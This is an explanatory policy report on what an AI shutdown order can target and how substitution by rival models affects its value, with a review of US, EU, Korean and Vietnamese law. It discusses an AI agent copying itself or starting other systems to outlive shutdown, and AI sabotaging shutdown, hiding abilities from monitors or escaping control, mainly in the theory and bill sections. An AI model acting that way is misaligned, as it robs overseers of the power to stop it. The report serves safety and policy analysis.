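# What an AI shutdown switches off: a model, a provider, a capability or a whole class of systems

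## Four things a shutdown can name

An AI shutdown, or halt, is any order or act that temporarily or permanently stops an AI system from running or keeps people from using it. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency stops, and in 2026 American lawmakers proposed that AI companies should have them too, under the name "kill switches". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that some of the proposals would also let government officials order the stop. Such an order has to name a target, but *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) lists "what it shuts off" among the things that remain unclear.

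Suppose intruders are breaking into hospital networks, and investigators find that the intruders are using one AI model to search the hospitals' software for flaws and write code that exploits them. The model also carries out long stretches of each break-in without anyone typing commands. A government official can issue a shutdown order and has to decide what to name in it.

The narrowest of the four options is to withdraw that *model version*, meaning one fixed set of learned numbers, released under a name, with its maker's safeguards. The intruders lose the tool they were using this morning, but the same company's previous model and every rival's models stay available. If any of those can find the same flaws, the intruders may need to change little more than a line in a settings file.

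The official could instead shut down the *provider*, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it. That would also shut off the previous model and any of the company's tools that the hospitals were using to transcribe notes or answer the phone. Rival companies would keep operating, and any copies of the company's models already outside its control would keep working.

Or the order could name a *capability*, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and ban it in every AI system. On paper this is the best fit, because translation, tutoring and note-taking continue and the intruders can't switch to another AI system. But the order would reach only the companies that receive it and can obey it. The hospitals' security staff would also lose a tool, since they look for the same flaws in order to fix them.

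Last, the order could stop a whole *class* of systems, such as all those above a set threshold for training cost, computing power used in training, or score on some measured ability. That would affect many companies at once, most of which had no part in the attacks. Systems below the threshold would keep running, and attackers may not need a model above it to break into a hospital with ten-year-old software.

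None of the four orders removes malicious code already on a hospital's machines, because that code runs without any model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could fail catastrophically, makes the general point that switching off a model works when it runs on known infrastructure, but works less well once its activity crosses several systems and organisations, or once people and other machines have acted on its outputs.

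### How a model reaches its users

The possible targets of a shutdown order depend on how a model reaches its users, which involves more steps than most users see.

Training an AI model produces a file containing a very long list of numbers, the *weights*, which define the model. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original intact.

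Users of the best-known commercial models never hold the weights. The provider keeps them on servers in data centers, and people send requests through an app, or their software sends them through an interface for programs (an API). Models are easiest to stop when they are run this way. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, described the local case to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*: "You literally unplug a cable." A provider can also shut out a single customer, which is a much smaller step than any of the official's four orders. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls companies have over models already in use, notes that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, can slow down, suspend or end a single organisation's access. In the hospital case, that would be the obvious first step. It works if the company can tell which account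 belongs to the intruders and if they cannot open another.

Many business customers buy access to a model from a cloud company that resells it alongside computing power and storage, rather than from the developer. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon, for example, sells Claude to its own business customers through a service called Bedrock. A halt may not reach these customers at the same time, because the reseller may keep its own timetable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists the models the company is phasing out, gives dates only for the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud. In a routine retirement, a model can therefore remain available from a reseller after its developer has stopped offering it. A government could presumably write an emergency order to cover both, but it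 would have to include resellers deliberately.

A shutdown can also name the program wrapped around the model. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make it do more, a developer joins it to software that reads the model's output, carries out the action it describes (opening a file, running a command, logging in to an account), feeds the result back and asks for the next step. The combination is called an *agent*, and in the hospital attacks the surrounding program is the part that accesses the network. This program often comes from a different company than the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on just three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Nine of the 30 let the user choose among providers.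 If a model is withdrawn, users of those nine can pick another, but Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, ran only on OpenAI's models and would have had nothing to fall back on.

A shutdown can also target the agent program, but not every agent has a documented way to do this. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that act on their own had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms only allow stopping every agent at once or taking down the whole installation. The index covers what companies publish, so some of the missing controls may exist undocumented, but an official with a shutdown order cannot use a control they don't know about. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) draws the legal consequence of this layering: the developer, the business that deploys the agent and the operator of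 the infrastructure can each stop part of an agent's activity, but none of them can stop all of it.

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the file for anyone to download, so people can run these models without a provider that could shut down the server or close their accounts. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), one of the early guides to restricting a model after its release, excludes open models on the grounds that the restrictions it discusses are "largely unenforceable" for them. If the hospital intruders run a downloaded model on their own machines, no one who receives an order to withdraw it can carry it out.

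Closed weights can end up in the same position through theft or a leak. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues work through, the weights of one company's model leak, and outsiders use it to find ways past the filters on a second company's stronger model. The second company has to take its product off the market, even though the leaked model caused the trouble, because only the second company's model can still be switched off.

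### Where the units blur

The official's four options overlap. The model in the hospital attacks falls under at least three of them, because it is a model version, belongs to a provider and has the capability. It may also be over the threshold, which would put it under the fourth. The boundaries of each option are also unclear, each in a different way.

A shutdown can name one version of a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity screening lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure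 companies. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry screening off and the cybersecurity screening on.

If intruders had got round the screening on the public product, an order to "withdraw that version" could apply to that product alone or to the weights. Withdrawing only the product would leave the same weights running for the defenders, some of whom might be rescuing the hospitals, while withdrawing the weights would take the model from both groups. The definition above counts the public product and the defenders' product as two versions because their safeguards differ, so a drafter who writes "the model" has not specified whether the order covers one or both.

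Shutting down a provider stops far more than the emergency requires. In early December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 model names as active, and two more that it was phasing out but that still answered requests. Closing the company to stop one of them would stop all 18. The limits of a provider are also hard to define. Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock and sells access to it, so Amazon is also a provider of Claude, and an order addressed only to Anthropic would not necessarily turn Bedrock off. The term can also cover a company like HubSpot, which provides an agent but not the model inside it.

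Nobody owns a capability such as finding software flaws the way Anthropic owns the weights of Mythos 5. Many models from different companies have that skill to varying degrees, so a shutdown order can only target each company's means of restricting it. O'Brien and colleagues list many of these, including filtering a model's outputs, training it further to remove a dangerous ability, and limiting which tools it can use or how far it can act alone. They also note that the common technique of training a model to favour the kinds of answers people rate highly steers it away from dangerous outputs but leaves the underlying ability in place.

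Screening is difficult because someone has to decide what to block. Attack and defence use the same techniques, so a filter strict enough to stop an intruder also stops some harmless work. Anthropic deliberately made its screening on Fable 5 broad, accepted that it would catch innocent requests, and reported that it triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This had no effect on what other companies' models would answer. An order to disable a capability everywhere would depend on many companies, which will not all draw the line in the same place. A capability can also be copied into other models. The same announcement describes large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's outputs, a practice known as distillation. A skill copied this way stays available after the original model is gone.

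An order to shut down a whole class of systems depends on the test for which systems belong to it. Training cost is fixed once training ends, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular system can hack into a hospital. A measured ability is closer to what the official cares about, but it can change. O'Brien and colleagues warn that new tools and new ways of building agents can raise what a released model can do long after its developer tested it, so the same weights could fall below the threshold in spring and above it by autumn. A class-wide order also requires somebody to know where all the systems are running. For that reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) ties emergency shutdown to measures for locating chips, controlling how they are used and limiting the spread of models. It calls the shutdown itself relatively straightforward only if the systems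 are still inside data centers. Vermeer, who thought the local case trivial, told Hall that stopping AI on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

### Suspended, withdrawn or deleted

A shutdown can be more or less final, whichever unit it applies to. O'Brien and colleagues use the term for four separate acts: pulling a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying it along with its associated data and systems, and banning its return until it passes an independent review. The most important distinction for someone writing an order is between suspending the model, withdrawing it from sale and deleting its weights.

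A suspension stops access but allows it to be restored later. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in this sense when it took them offline on June 12, 2026, after a directive from the US government. Perez records that Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1.

A withdrawal means a provider stops offering a model, with no date for its return. Providers routinely retire old models for reasons unrelated to danger, such as freeing up capacity for new ones. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and recommends a replacement. After the retirement date, requests to the old model return an error. OpenAI also gives notice and, according to *Beyond Training*, leaves customers to switch models themselves.

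A company can retire a model without deleting its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could offer them again. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process under this policy. To a customer, such a model is gone, but its weights are still in a file that someone could steal or the company could put back on a server.

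Only deletion destroys the model file itself. American law has a precedent for it. Perez lists model-deletion orders among the stopping powers that courts and agencies already hold, and cites the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. Deletion is permanent only if every copy is destroyed. If thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, their copies remain after the developer's file is gone. In the hospital case, deletion might also destroy evidence the investigators want of how the intruders got in. An official who is unsure on the first morning which model is to blame has good reason to begin with a suspension, which is the easiest to reverse if the guess is wrong.

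With four units and three degrees of finality, the official has a dozen possible orders, not counting combinations. To choose among them, the official needs evidence about which units a halt can reach in practice and what will replace the thing halted. A halt's reach depends on whether anyone can carry out the order at the developer, at the reseller, in the agent program and on unregistered machines. As for replacement, O'Brien and colleagues expected in 2023 that a shutdown would send a company's customers to its competitors, and intruders can switch too. If they are back inside the hospital networks that afternoon with a different model, the order will mainly have deprived the hospitals of their transcription service.

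## Theory: when replacement systems cancel a shutdown

How much the official's order helps in the hospital case depends on how many of the break-ins continue with another model, and on how well that model carries them out. Competition authorities consider a similar kind of substitution when two companies want to merge. The Justice Department's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, part of the US merger guidance, defines the *diversion ratio* as the fraction of the sales one product loses, after a price rise or some other change in terms, that goes to a second product. For markets where buyers bargain or hold auctions, the guidance also mentions a version that fits a shutdown better: the rate at which customers would buy from one firm if the other were not available.

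### The basic arithmetic

Suppose a model does harm at a rate *h* for each unit of use (break-ins per million requests, say) and an official switches it off. A share *d* of the use moves to a replacement, which does harm at a rate *k*, and the rest of the use stops. For each unit of use, the halt takes away *h* and the replacement puts back *d* × *k*. Dividing by *h* gives the share of the original harm that the halt removes:

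fraction removed = 1 − *d*(*k*/*h*)

If 90 percent of the use moves (*d* = 0.9) and the replacement is 80 percent as harmful (*k*/*h* = 0.8), then 72 percent of the harm continues and the halt removes 28 percent. If the same share moves to a replacement that is 1.5 times as harmful as the original, total harm becomes 135 percent of what it was, a rise of 35 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The report later covers test results on differences between models and usage data on switching.

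| Share of use that moves | Replacement half as harmful | 80 percent as harmful | Equally harmful | 1.5 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 85% removed | 76% removed | 70% removed | 55% removed |
| 60 percent | 70% removed | 52% removed | 40% removed | 10% removed |
| 90 percent | 55% removed | 28% removed | 10% removed | 35% added |

A halt backfires only when *k*/*h* is greater than 1/*d*. If half the use moves, the replacement has to be more than twice as harmful as the original for the halt to increase harm. If 90 percent moves, 1.12 times as harmful is enough. If the replacement is no worse than the original, the halt may fail to reduce harm, but it can't increase it.

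Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, relies on the case where the replacement is worse. The company argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It says this has not happened yet. The argument concerns pausing development, not switching off a released model, but the same arithmetic applies. It also fits the policy's exceptions. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, which means *d* is close to zero. When all its competitors have strong protections, it also promises to delay, if necessary, until it matches their safety. In that case, *k* is small.

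GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, reports a second justification, that the old rules discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger burdensome measures or even a pause. Both arguments suit a company that would rather not stop. Every developer can make the first argument about every other developer, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. An official who hears the first argument should ask for estimates of *d* and *k*.

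*d* is hard to estimate because a product has no single diversion ratio, as Conlon and Mortimer (2021) show in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*. A small price rise moves the customers who were nearly ready to leave, while removing the product moves everyone, including the most loyal. In one set of car-market data, the estimate of how many buyers would give up on buying a car at all was around 30 percent lower when it was based on removing a model than when it was based on small price changes. A shutdown is a removal, so an estimate of *d* from customers' reactions to a price rise could be badly wrong.

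The average also doesn't show which users switch to another model. A school that loses its tutoring model may do without one for a month, while the hospital intruders will look for another within the hour. If the intruders account for all the harm, only their *d* matters, and the behavior of customers in general is a poor guide to it.

### Several replacements, full servers and slow switching

Users of a halted model will usually scatter across several others. Each replacement then has its own share and its own harm rate, and the formula subtracts all of them:

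fraction removed = 1 − (*d*₁*k*₁ + *d*₂*k*₂ + …)/*h*

Collins's Georgetown University course, *Merger Antitrust Law*, teaches the rule of thumb that a firm's lost customers divide among its rivals in proportion to their market shares. In one example, firm A has 50 percent of a market, and B, C and D have 25, 15 and 10 percent. When A loses sales, 15 percent of them leave the market. Splitting the other 85 percent by market share gives B 42.5 percent of A's lost sales, C 25.5 percent and D 17 percent.

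Now suppose the four firms are AI providers, and B's model is half as harmful as A's, C's is equally harmful and D's is three times as harmful. After a halt on A, the harm from A's former users is 0.21 + 0.26 + 0.51, or about 98 percent of what it was, so the halt removes only about 2 percent. D took in the fewest of these users but accounts for more than half of the remaining harm. The real result could easily be worse, because the rule assumes that people choose a replacement by size alone, and people who want a model that will write exploit code have a strong reason to choose D.

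Replacements also need spare computing power. The Justice Department notes that in ordinary markets, a firm with few sales but a lot of idle capacity can make up for a large rival's cut in output. If the other providers have room for only half of the halted model's use, *d* can't exceed 0.5, however many people want to switch. With a replacement 1.5 times as harmful, the halt then removes 25 percent of the harm instead of adding 35 percent. But limited capacity doesn't reliably prevent harm. Providers short of capacity may serve whoever pays most, and well-funded criminals can outbid a school. Over time, providers can add servers, possibly including ones the halted company has stopped renting. An intruder with a downloaded model and enough chips doesn't need room on a provider's servers.

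Moving takes time as well. If it takes *t* days and the halt lasts *T* days, the formula becomes:

fraction removed = 1 − (1 − *t*/*T*) × *d*(*k*/*h*)

In the bad case, where *d* = 0.9 and *k*/*h* = 1.5, a five-day halt removes all the harm if the move takes ten days, because nobody has switched before the halt ends. A 30-day halt gives ten days without harm, then 20 days at 135 percent of the old rate. That adds up to 27 days of the old harm, a reduction of 10 percent. The halt breaks even between day 38 and day 39, and keeping it in place longer does more harm than having no halt. The calculation assumes that the intruders don't postpone their attacks. If they wait five days and then attack the same hospitals, the halt has only delayed the harm, although a hospital can repair a lot of software in that time.

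A halt on a whole class switches off every model above the threshold, so users can turn only to a system below it, to human labour, or to nothing. *d* should then fall because fewer users will find a substitute worth having, and *k*/*h* should fall because the substitute will probably be weaker. If *d* dropped to 0.6 and *k*/*h* to 0.3, the halt would remove 82 percent of the harm.

That result depends on the threshold separating dangerous systems from harmless ones. If the order sets it by training cost, it may miss a cheap model that learned its skills from an expensive model's outputs. With *k*/*h* back at 1, the same halt removes 40 percent. The result also depends on compliance. The formula treats a model as outside the class if it meets the test but keeps running because its operator is abroad or holds a stolen copy. The formula also omits the value of what people lose, which an official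 has to weigh separately. A class halt takes tutoring, translation and defensive security work away from many more people than a halt on one model.

### Three kinds of harm

The formula assumes that a user who causes harm with one system will go on causing it with the next. That is a fair description of misuse, because people like the hospital intruders supply the intention themselves and can carry it out with any sufficiently capable model.

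User demand matters much less if the agent in the hospital networks is pursuing a goal of its own. Its ordinary customers, who use it to write invoices, can all move to another model without causing more break-ins. *d* might be as high as 1, but *k* is zero for this harm unless the other model would behave the same way. Halting one model version could then remove all of the harm.

The replacements that matter in this case are ones no customer chose. The agent may have copied itself to other machines or started other agents before it was switched off. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer explores the unusual proposal of giving an advanced AI the primary goal of being shut down, so that a system strong enough to escape its confinement would use that strength to switch itself off. One failure Conitzer wants to prevent is an AI that first starts several other powerful systems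 to ensure its own shutdown. An AI that wanted to keep running would have at least as good a reason to start such systems, and they would keep running after it was shut down. Customers who switch to rival models may also bring the harm back, if those models learned the same fault from similar training.

There may also be no misbehaving AI system to switch off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems do this work instead, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits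 has less reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen without anyone planning it and, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, while every AI system does what its owner asked.

Suppose a government foresaw this and switched off one popular model that companies use to manage their staff. Those companies would buy a rival product, because their competitors would still have one. *d* and *k*/*h* would both be close to 1, and the halt would remove almost nothing.

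The essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares a robust agent-agnostic process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of the walkers, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. The essay then tells several versions of a story in which competing companies automate until they trade mostly with one another and people lose control of them. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate to keep up. All of them end the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates further. The essay concludes that shutting down "this or that AI system or company" will not stop such a process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions behind it.

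Those stories are fiction, but a real accident shows the same pattern on a small scale. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) discusses the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive brake would look bad beside competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Shutting down the vision software would not have addressed the cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural, distinguishing them from misuse and accidents, and argue that in many situations the danger stays about the same after any one party changes its behaviour. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the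 slope was so steep than what set it off.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. No single agent or defining event causes this loss, so much of the remedy has to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

The argument that no single system is at fault has a weak point. If an AI manager really served its company's shareholders, it is not obvious why it would keep making decisions that ruin them when it could warn them or help negotiate a truce with competitors. Some of the AI managers may be disloyal, in which case they are at fault and switching them off would help. Or they may all be loyal, but each board tells its system to stop asking for approval because asking slows the company down, and no board will change that order unless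 the others do. Only the second explanation supports the claim that halting particular systems is pointless, and it is unclear from the stories which one is right.

The argument also does not rule out a broad halt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A long halt on a wide class of systems would make that assumption false. With no comparable AI to buy, companies would have to hire people again, which is the reverse of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

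A class halt is hard to carry out because people depend on the systems. In the story with the automated banks, governments find no way to shut the companies down without a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a more ordinary version, in which an organisation has the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but no workable alternative to it. Even if a class halt succeeded, the competition between companies could resume when it ended.

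### The case for narrow halts

Halting one model looks counterproductive when users want to do harm and an equally capable replacement is ready. On the first morning, the official in the hospital case doesn't know whether the emergency is of this kind. Suppose the official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the fault is peculiar to this model. If it is, the halt removes all the harm. If it isn't, assume the bad case, in which harm rises by 35 percent. On average, the halt still reduces harm by about a third. On these numbers, it is worth trying as long as the chance of a peculiar fault is above roughly one in four.

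An official might also be more willing to order a narrow halt. Switching off one model inconveniences its customers, but most of them can use another, whereas switching off a whole class may disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day. An official who can order only the broader shutdown will want stronger evidence before acting, and may wait too long. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a precautionary shutdown can respond to warning signs alone, without a complete explanation. Such a shutdown is much easier to justify when a mistake costs two days of one company's revenue.

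Because an official can lift a narrow halt quickly, it can also serve as an experiment. If the break-ins stop when the model is shut down and resume when it is turned back on, investigators have good reason to suspect that model. If the break-ins continue at the same pace during the halt, the official has evidence for a wider order. The halt also gives engineers a few days to repair the model and hospitals a few days to repair their software.

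When customers can easily switch providers, a halt is less effective as protection, but it can be a stronger penalty for the halted provider. A provider that loses its customers to a competitor for a week has a reason to test its next model more carefully, but also to keep quiet about faults that might lead to a halt.

These advantages shrink with each halt. After the first, the intruders will keep an account with a second provider, or a downloaded model, ready for the next. Switching may then take them ten minutes instead of ten days, so a narrow halt would delay them much less.

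### A replacement chosen in advance

If users will switch to another system anyway, a provider or a government can try to choose which one. Under a proposal called *safe fallback*, regulators would require AI providers to prepare for the loss of a model that does important work. If that model were shut down, its work would pass to a weaker model that people have more reason to trust, or to software without AI. The precedent is the backup generator that keeps a hospital running through a power cut.

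In the hospital case, the company would switch off its new model and immediately move the transcription work to an older one, with instructions rewritten to suit it. The company would also watch more closely for misuse, and the hospitals would call in extra security staff. Once engineers had fixed the fault, the work would go back to the new model. Everyone involved would have rehearsed these steps beforehand. Anthropic's Fable 5 already did something similar for single requests, screening them and passing risky ones to an older model. Safe fallback extends the idea to everything a model does.

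The formula shows why a planned fallback is attractive. In the bad case, 90 percent of the use moves to a replacement 1.5 times as harmful, and harm rises by 35 percent. Suppose instead that 80 percent moves to the fallback, which is a fifth as harmful as the original, 15 percent moves to the more harmful replacement and 5 percent stops. The remaining harm is 0.16 + 0.225 = 0.385 of the original level, so the halt removes about 61 percent.

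That figure is misleading for deliberate misuse. The intruders don't want a weaker model, so they will be among the 15 percent who leave. If they cause all the harm, the relevant diversion ratio is theirs, which is still 0.9 or more, and the fallback has no effect on the break-ins. It still gives the hospitals a working service and keeps ordinary customers from moving to the provider with the weakest protections, which is part of what Anthropic fears from a lone pause. But it resolves the objection about replacement only for users who will accept whatever model they are given.

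How many users accept a fallback model depends on how good it is. A very weak model may be very safe, but customers with work to finish will leave it for a competitor. A stronger one keeps more of them but carries more of the original risk. A class halt eases this trade-off because it also shuts down the strongest competitors, so a modest fallback may be the best option available. Users would also find a class halt hard to bear without a fallback.

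Switching to a planned fallback works best against an agent pursuing its own goal, provided the fallback doesn't share the fault. Conitzer considers what would happen if people came to depend on a powerful AI that then found a way to shut itself down. They could perhaps return to slightly less capable predecessors, as long as the damage was not too immediate. But if the AI succeeded because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the earlier versions might now be able to shut themselves down too. An emergency halt could run into the same problem, because a published trick for taking over the new model may also work on the old one.

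For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for fallback capacity that is independent enough of the failure. Spare copies of the same model in another data center keep a service running when a server breaks, but if the model itself is the problem, someone has to find those copies and switch them off too.

Conitzer worries that people would restart an AI without learning enough from its shutdown, and would repeat this with increasing risks. A fallback lowers the pressure to restart because essential work continues, but customers paying for the better model will still want it back.

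Safe fallback is least effective against the kind of harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a company moves its decisions from a strong AI to a weak one, AI is still making them. If the switch is painless, the company also has one less reason to keep people who can do the work. A fallback to people would help more, but it requires training staff and giving them regular practice while the machines are working well. A hospital whose clinicians haven't written up a consultation by hand in ten years still has the right to switch off its transcription model, but it may not be able to manage without it on a busy morning.

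## Legal texts: what governments may order switched off

Perez finds no American law written for AI that lets a public authority halt a system in operation, so in the United States the official in the hospital case would have no AI law to act under. Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their strongest models. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department used export-control law when it acted against two of Anthropic's models the same month. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein criticised that episode, arguing that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent rules for when to use it (summarised in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

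Officials might learn of an incident through state reporting laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the agency that receives the report any power to stop the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity quickly, and that if a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

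Other countries have gone a little further. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven. That share depends partly on the sample, which includes thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, counted separately, and about a dozen voluntary codes, technical standards and corporate policies. Of the seven, only three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it runs. The other four close off a service or a particular use. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a provider has 96 hours to revoke the license of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

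Perez asks four questions about any stop. What can people interrupt, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects? Who may order the stop, and over whose objection? What evidence is enough? Whose knowledge counts when someone starts, checks or disputes the stop? The answers are easy for an escalator, because the button stops the stairs, anyone may press it, and anyone can see when a person is caught in the steps. For an AI model, each answer is open to dispute, and the unit of shutdown depends mainly on the first two.

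| Text | What it can switch off | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | One company's AI system, or an account, user or pattern of use | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Bill, not law |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk system in one organisation's hands | The organisation using it | Law |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A risky system that breaks the rules | National authorities | Law |
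| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model | European Commission | Law |
| South Korea, Informatization Act | An AI service or system | Head of any central government agency | Law |
| Vietnam, AI law | A system involved in a serious incident | Its developer or provider, or the state | Law |
| California SB 1047 | A model, its training and the derivatives its developer controls | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
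| California executive order | Frontier models, if the state later legislates | Nobody yet | Recommendations only |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | A dangerous model | A new federal regulator | Not law |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Congress, in the text itself | Bill, not law |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23, 2026. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

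The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at cloud market prices. It covers a company only if it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or an application programming interface (API). The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would revise these definitions every year.

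Each company covered would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output (in the bill's terms, stop *inference*);
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the government identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

In the hospital case, the third measure could mean closing the intruders' account or blocking everyone who sends similar requests. Blocking that pattern of use comes close to halting a capability, though only at one company.

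The bill also contains a longer list of graduated measures, meant to match the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow the system down, limit its computing power, disable or restrict one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version, the planned fallback described above. But the bill only requires CISA to *consider* mandating these measures when it writes its rules. CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

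Under a separate emergency power, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order "the covered entity at issue" to take proportionate action if the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The action "may include" any of the four actions in the first list. That wording probably allows an order to disable one capability, but a company could dispute that reading.

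An incident counts if the system sabotages an instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or escapes control. An action by the system that its developer or operator did not intend also counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.

These triggers fit some emergencies badly. The hospital intruders are using the model deliberately, so it is not obviously out of control. Its developer never intended the break-ins, but the official could act on that ground only after ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, describes a power to act when a system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The text of the emergency power is narrower, because the incident must already have happened.

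The definition of lost control sets no minimum level of harm. It covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could include an agent that misreads an instruction and reorganises the wrong folder. Only the requirement that an order be proportionate prevents the government from shutting down a major model over such a mistake.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to two events of summer 2026: the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic, and a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The emergency power probably would not have clearly covered either one. The government objected that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's public model, and none of the four triggers describes that.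 The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, and the bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could answer that the models had left the test.

An order under the bill would in effect suspend the system, because the company must preserve the system's weights and operating records. The company must also warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, which CISA must then verify by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill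 sets no conditions for lifting an order.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is more than fourteen times what it earns from the technology in a day. For the largest providers, it would be much smaller relative to what they earn.

The bill has not become law. In early October it was still with a House subcommittee and Moran was its only cosponsor, according to Perez. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. TechTarget, a technology publisher, reports that some companies are already putting similar provisions into their contracts with AI vendors.

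### Rivals, resellers and downloaded copies

Suppose the Secretary shuts down the model in the hospital case, and the intruders move to a rival company's equivalent that afternoon. The first order doesn't apply to the rival, which is not "the covered entity at issue". To shut down the second model, the Secretary would need to determine that it had also been involved in a covered incident. If the only available ground was harm done, the second model might itself have to cause ten deaths or $100 million of damage, because the bill doesn't provide for adding up harm across companies. In terms of the earlier formula, the bill lets the government remove *h* but not act on *d* or *k* in advance.

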